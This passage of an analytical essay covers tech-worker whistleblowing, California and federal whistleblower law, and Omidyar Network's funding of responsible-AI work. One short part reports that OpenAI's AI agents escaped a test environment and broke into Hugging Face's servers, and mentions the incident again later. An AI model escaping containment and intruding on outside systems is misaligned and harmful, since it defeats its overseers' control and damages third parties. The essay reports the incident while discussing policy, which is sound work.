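In *Preparedness is Power*, the Handbook's opening page, Ozoma writes that the guides are neither instructions for whistleblowing nor an appeal to do it. She calls it an individual decision that people should make only after weighing the risks. She also thanks Drinkwater and Williams for giving her the time and respect to do the work "honestly and independently". This is some evidence that they kept their promise to listen rather than own, although it comes from someone whose project they funded.

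The caution is sensible, because a funder that urged people to blow the whistle would be asking them to take a risk it did not share. Ozoma told Hendrix that everyone she knew who had come forward had suffered for it, through a lost job, lost health insurance or a lawsuit. Her first advice to a potential whistleblower was to work out whether they could afford it.

The relief track was meant for people who could not, but Omidyar Network does not appear to have built it. The February slides described it as "still being scoped out", and neither the Handbook nor its launch announcements mention such a fund. The Solidarity Fund already existed and does a little of the same work, but it gives tech workers a single payment of $2,500, about four weeks' pay at $15 an hour.

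Drinkwater and Williams wanted to help both senior engineers and cafeteria workers, but without the money, the Handbook is most useful to people who already have savings. A senior engineer can hire the lawyer recommended in the legal guide and live for a year without a salary, while a cafeteria worker who reads the same guide will learn that speaking out would be ruinous.

### The Silenced No More Act

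Ozoma was also trying to change the law. On 8 February 2021, the day before her talk, California state senator Connie Leyva introduced the Silenced No More Act. Earthseed co-sponsored it with the California Employment Lawyers Association and Equal Rights Advocates. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October, and it took effect on 1 January 2022.

California already restricted secrecy agreements about sexual harassment, sexual assault and sex discrimination, but not about harassment or discrimination based on race, disability, age, religion or other protected characteristics. A worker who had faced both sexism and racism, as Ozoma says she did, could therefore be free to talk about the sexism but not the racism. The Act extended the rules to every kind of workplace harassment and discrimination that state law forbids, so companies in California can no longer write agreements that stop workers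 from talking about any of it.

Ozoma then asked companies to apply the same policy to staff elsewhere, and argued to their shareholders that investors benefit from knowing about wrongdoing. By November 2021, Expensify and Twilio had agreed, but Apple had refused, and she had filed a shareholder resolution against it.

She told Hendrix that most of the prominent technology accountability groups she had asked to support the bill were not interested. Leyva and the co-sponsors deserve the credit for the law. Omidyar Network contributed by taking Ozoma on as an adviser and giving the bill a platform on its second day.

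The Act covers what employers do to workers, but gives no new protection to someone who wants to reveal what a product does to its users.

### Can workers change a company?

All this spending is based on the premise that workers can make a company do things its executives otherwise wouldn't. The best evidence comes from Google in 2018. Thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. The company also dropped Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after staff protests. Jack Poulson, a senior scientist who resigned over Dragonfly, later contributed to the Handbook's legal guide.

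Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, writes in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (2025) that such victories have become less common. He says that companies have adapted by retaliating more, and that some now sign contracts that bar them from cancelling in response to pressure from workers. Such a clause removes the option that Google took with Maven, because even a manager whom the staff have persuaded can't withdraw without breaking the contract.

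Abdalla searched American newspapers up to March 2025 for reports of action by staff at Google and Microsoft. He started with 11,859 articles and found 153 separate actions, including petitions, leaks, lawsuits and resignations. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and has since fallen.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Abdalla counted workers' actions but not how many succeeded, and his claim about success rests on examples. The fall in actions could reflect fear of retaliation, but he acknowledges that newspapers may have lost interest. Two companies also can't represent the whole industry. Still, his account of how companies responded is plausible, because employers saw from Maven what their staff could do and probably prepared for the next time.

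The causes of the protests raise another difficulty for Drinkwater's argument. The largest group, 28 percent, concerned pay, benefits and employment status, while 16 percent concerned diversity or identity, 14 percent war or Palestine, and 10 percent sexual harassment. Workers mostly use their power on their own behalf, as unions always have. Supporting them for that reason is sound, but it differs from expecting them to protect the public. Workers' interests match the public's when, for example, content moderators want more time to review each post, but they can also conflict, because staff who own shares benefit from growth.

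Abdalla also asked current and former activists at the two companies to rank actions by risk and by impact. The actions they thought most effective also tended to be the riskiest, with a correlation of 0.58 (1 would be a perfect match). They rated leaking as highly effective, and leaking under one's own name as both more effective and more dangerous. Only five people completed the full exercise, but if they are right, a funder could do most by reducing what people lose when they speak out, as the relief track would have done.

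### Whistleblower protection at AI companies

A law against retaliation can reduce the same losses for far more people than a fund can. The need for such a law at AI companies became obvious in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he put nearly $2 million in equity at risk, and that the company backed down after press coverage. The Silenced No More Act would not have helped him, because he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI, not discrimination.

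That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

California responded in 2025 with SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It protects some staff who report a danger, but Sayidali and colleagues object that the danger must be "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed eligibility. The new protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may not cover an engineer on another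 team who finds a problem, and they do not cover the cafeteria staff in Drinkwater and Williams's movement.

A federal bill would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill would cover independent contractors and former employees, and would require only that whistleblowers act in good faith.

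In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. Under the federal bill, the employee would not have had to name a law that the company was breaking or show that 50 people might die.

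The bill went to the Senate committee that handles health and labour. Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried a quicker route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of late August, Congress had not enacted either version.

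Even with a good statute, workers would still face the problem of proving why an employer dismissed them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that they had broken policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

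## Omidyar Network's work on AI and Drinkwater's own statements

Drinkwater left Omidyar Network around the time ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made AI the technology industry's main subject. Most of the firm's work on AI came after she left, and she has said fairly little about AI herself.

### Drinkwater on AI

In her early remarks, Drinkwater treated AI as one more product that can carry human prejudice. Her 2018 complaint about biased data and her praise for the head of Kairos, the facial recognition company, both concerned such prejudice. In the same essay, she wrote that control of technology lay with "too small and similar-looking a group", and she wanted product teams to vary in where they came from and what they had studied, as well as in gender and ethnicity. In 2020, algorithmic bias was one of the eight risks in Ethical Explorer. That summer she called for clear regulation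 of the largest companies, but she was discussing their size and power rather than AI.

She has since talked about her own use of AI. In an interview in about September 2025 with Chief Word Officer, a newsletter about writing, she said that an AI tool takes notes on all her calls and that she had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for research. But she said she would not paste Claude's text into her investment memos, where she works out why a start-up is worth backing. She reaches her conclusions by writing them down, and "nothing should get in the way of that". The rule makes particular sense for her because she runs her fund alone and has no partners to catch a bad argument.

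Her larger worry was that reading and writing are becoming "a kind of luxury good". She expected a small group to keep up the habit while many others lost the time for it or decided they didn't need it. She said people who can't construct a letter or an argument lose power, and mentioned her grandmother, who left school at 12. Her evidence was mostly anecdotal, drawn from what she had seen among her son's classmates. The worry resembles her older arguments that products can gradually shift power away from ordinary people even when nobody designed them to do harm. She has also invested in Ellipsus, a Berlin company that makes a collaborative writing tool, and said its users could not find what they needed in "any AI-first tool".

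None of these essays and interviews gives a view on highly advanced AI, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or the risk of human extinction.

### A vision from before ChatGPT

Omidyar Network's *Our Vision for a Responsible Tech Future*, dated September 2022, lists five staff members as contributors, including the chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, and his eventual successor, Michele Jawando. Drinkwater is not listed. The firm argued that society should decide what it wants and then steer technology towards it, instead of repairing the damage afterwards. It named six things a healthy system needs: wider participation, stronger ethics and transparency, new economic assumptions, meaningful oversight, more varied innovation, and more say for consumers.

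AI comes up mostly under ethics. The firm wanted to begin with algorithmic bias, because software already influenced decisions about hiring, lending, housing and criminal justice. It also cited a proposal by Tolga Kurtoglu, a former head of the research company PARC, for an AI equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder would help investigators work out why a system acted as it did.

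The firm rejected the idea that regulation kills innovation. Financial technology has attracted much venture capital even though banking is heavily regulated, and companies developed mRNA vaccines against Covid in less than nine months under strict medical rules. These examples show that innovation can survive regulation, but they don't show that any particular rule is harmless. The firm acknowledged that opponents of new housing have misused environmental rules to block it.

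Several of Drinkwater's themes recur. The firm complained that venture capital rewards "exponential growth at all costs" and makes companies answer to investors before users and workers. It added that the pension funds and university endowments that supply venture capital could demand better conduct, a remedy missing from her 2019 essay. It also concluded from Ethical Explorer that getting companies to look beyond their own product is essential but "a long road". This doesn't show that she was the source of these ideas. Kubzansky ran the firm for nearly all her time there and for years afterwards, and colleagues often come to share arguments.

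One belief the firm wanted people to give up was that technology is advancing inexorably towards a "singularity" beyond human control. A footnote lists Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the sources of the assumption that it is too late to act. That is unfair to Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* urges people to work out how to control very capable AI before anyone builds it.

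### The strategy since 2024

In July 2024 Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it would stop running separate programmes on the economy and on belonging and concentrate on technology. It reserved a quarter of its 2025 programme budget for final grants to organisations it would no longer support.

The strategy that Omidyar Network (2025) described the following May has three parts. Under "culture", the firm pays for journalism and for stories that change how people think about technology. Under "governance", it supports groups working on competition, privacy, safety, legal liability and workers' rights, in Washington and in important states. Under "business", it invests in companies it considers responsible and tries to persuade other investors to be more careful about AI. Drinkwater had also wanted a stronger position for workers, different investors and a common story about responsible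 technology. But the firm was also reviving an older practice. It said its work before 2018 had included backing technology companies with new ideas about governance.

### The generative AI portfolio

In December 2023, before its new strategy, Omidyar Network (2023) committed an initial $30 million to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other material. It aimed to bring more people into the debate, stop a few companies from dominating, and see that workers share the gains. Some of the money was for venture funds that back companies using AI in medical diagnosis, chip design and batteries, so not all of it was for grants.

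Four grants show what the firm was buying. The sums and approval dates come from Omidyar Network's own list.

Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI auditor Rumman Chowdhury, received $200,000 in October 2023 to expand its testing of AI models. This included "red teaming", in which people try to make a model misbehave to find its faults. Chowdhury said at the launch that the money had already helped her group design such exercises. That is some evidence that the funding had an effect, but it doesn't show whether any company fixed the faults the exercises found.

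Economic Security Project Action received $400,000 in November 2023 to develop proposals for governing AI with the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. These were to include a public option, which would give people an alternative to private companies' services. According to Omidyar Network's *Who We Are*, the firm was still urging governments to adopt public options in 2025.

The third recipient was part of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions. The recipient named at the launch was its Technology Institute, which was to help workers tell legislators how AI affects their jobs. The grant list instead shows $250,000 for the AFL-CIO Working for America Institute, approved on 19 December, possibly for the same project. The federation's institute also agreed in 2023 to work with Microsoft on AI in the workplace, but a grant approved so late in the year is very unlikely to have led to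 that agreement.

The Associated Press received $250,000 that December. The AP says the firm supports its coverage of AI and society, and that the AP alone controls what it publishes.

These are modest sums. The firm's average investment in 2023 and 2024 was $205,000. Its foundation arm, Omidyar Network Fund, paid about $38 million in grants in 2024 and held $382 million in assets, according to its *Return of Private Foundation* for that year. To judge its impact, the firm looks for early signs that the conditions for change are in place, and it describes its part in what it achieves with partners as a "contribution". This is honest, since one small grant rarely changes a law by itself, but it makes failure very hard to recognise.

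### Shares in Anthropic

In early 2024 Omidyar Network also bought shares in the AI company Anthropic from FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. It spent $1.5 million, the Ford Foundation $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. Together they bought less than 1 percent of the shares FTX was selling, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Kubzansky said of their influence, "We're under no illusions".

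Omidyar Network (2024) hoped that investors who cared about Anthropic's mission would help protect its work on safety. It also praised the company's "long-term benefit trust", which can appoint some of the directors and so limits what investors can make the company do. These two ideas are in tension, because the trust also limits the influence of investors who care about the mission.

Kubzansky mainly asked that workers have a say when their employers introduce AI. He imagined Anthropic giving its customers a "best practices" toolkit, but customers could ignore it, just as they could the ethics toolkits. The three foundations had no special agreement with Anthropic to hold it to social goals. They accepted that their reputation might make the company look good even if it later broke its promises, and said they would sell their shares if it did. Selling so few shares would not hurt Anthropic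 financially, so the threat depends on publicity.

Drinkwater and Aniyia Williams had concluded in 2021 that executives would not reform the industry. In making the purchase, the firm seems to have gone back to trusting good leaders, but it was also relying on Anthropic's legal structure, which is better than relying on character alone.

### Jawando and the missing framework

Omidyar Network (2026) announced on 11 March that Jawando would become chief executive. She is a civil rights lawyer and former Google executive who joined the firm in 2021 and became its president in 2025. Kubzansky was leaving to build a new organisation that would try to steer AI investment towards the public good.

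The Associated Press interviewed Jawando for *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (2026). It reported that the Trump administration had retaliated against Anthropic that week for refusing to give the military unrestricted use of its technology. Jawando said the problem was that "we don't have a public governance framework", which leaves a handful of companies to set the limits on very powerful tools. She did not think the answer was to sort companies into responsible and irresponsible ones.

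This is an overstatement if taken literally, because California has SB 53 and the European Union has its AI law. But the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and President Trump had signed an order to curtail state rules. Jawando's argument holds even if Anthropic was right to refuse, since another company could have agreed. The firm plans to keep supporting advocates of regulation and to work with state legislatures. One of its partners, the Model Alliance, championed a New York law that requires fashion workers' consent before anyone makes a digital replica of them. The law is a more definite result than any that can be shown for the four grants above, though the credit belongs to the campaigners and legislators.

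Kubzansky said that technology companies will always outspend philanthropy. Jawando described the gap in resources as a "David and Goliath kind of asymmetry", and her response is to bring more foundations and more working people into the debate. The Associated Press disclosed its funding from Omidyar Network below the article, but didn't mention that Omidyar Network had bought shares in Anthropic. Readers needed to know this because Omidyar Network's incoming chief executive was discussing Anthropic's quarrel with the government.

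### Humanity AI

The main attempt to narrow the gap is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that Omidyar Network co-chairs with the MacArthur Foundation. It began in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Other members include the Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations. Kubzansky credits Jawando with drawing in funders that had done less on AI, such as the Doris Duke and Lumina foundations.

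The pledge averages $10 million a year for each member, but the announcement doesn't list individual contributions. Members make grants that fit the coalition's aims from their own budgets, and also pay into a shared fund. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell how much of the $500 million the foundations would have spent on AI anyway.

The shared fund's grants are easier to trace. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000, to recipients such as the AI Now Institute and the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on AI. Another $3 million supports a project led by the research institute Data & Society. The project will begin with meetings in libraries, where people will discuss how their communities could direct the use of AI.

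The remaining $10 million was for an open competition, which Humanity AI (2026) announced on 10 September. It invited American nonprofits to propose community-led projects in education, work or the arts, and prioritized openly available AI models over closed ones. Applications closed on 21 October. Omidyar Network doesn't accept unsolicited proposals itself, so the competition opens funding to groups that its staff would not otherwise have found.

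### Funders who put catastrophe first

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has a different view of what is most urgent. It is a large funder of work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, and its main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave Redwood Research a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That is more than Omidyar Network's initial commitment to generative AI.

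The case for prioritizing catastrophic risks from AI is partly arithmetic. Coefficient Giving has long chosen causes by asking how much is at stake, how many others are working on the problem and whether money can help. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill a billion people. The expected loss is then 10 million lives, which is larger than almost any harm AI does today. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a government can ban a biased hiring program and compensate the people it rejected. The weak point of this argument is that its result depends on the 1 percent figure, which nobody can measure.

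Omidyar Network gave its reasons in 2023. It commissioned focus groups, which thought, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), that harms such as "racial bias, deepfakes and protecting IP" should come before existential risk. The firm was also worried about concentrated markets and slow action by Congress. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Kubzansky quoted the May 2023 statement in which more than 350 people working in AI called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. He used it as evidence that even the industry wanted rules.

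Focus groups suit a funder that wants the public to have more power, and they fit Drinkwater's promise to listen. They can show what people want from AI, but they are a poor way to learn how likely a disaster is, so they can't settle which risk is larger. Humanity AI has a similar gap. It lists security among its five subjects, but MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* illustrates security with driverless cars and automated credit decisions. A funder can reasonably leave work on catastrophic risks to others, as long as others fund it.

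The two kinds of work also overlap more than the argument over priorities suggests. Redwood was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so money given to guard against a future danger had paid for expertise needed in the present. Independent testing and whistleblower protection similarly help against both biased and dangerous products.

Both camps may soon be joined by much richer funders. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects those sales to create the world's largest charities. Anthropic has said it will put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares*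 (2026). In Jawando's comparison, Goliath would then be partly funding David. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. A watchdog funded this way would have a reason to hope the companies' shares do well, even if no donor told it what to say.
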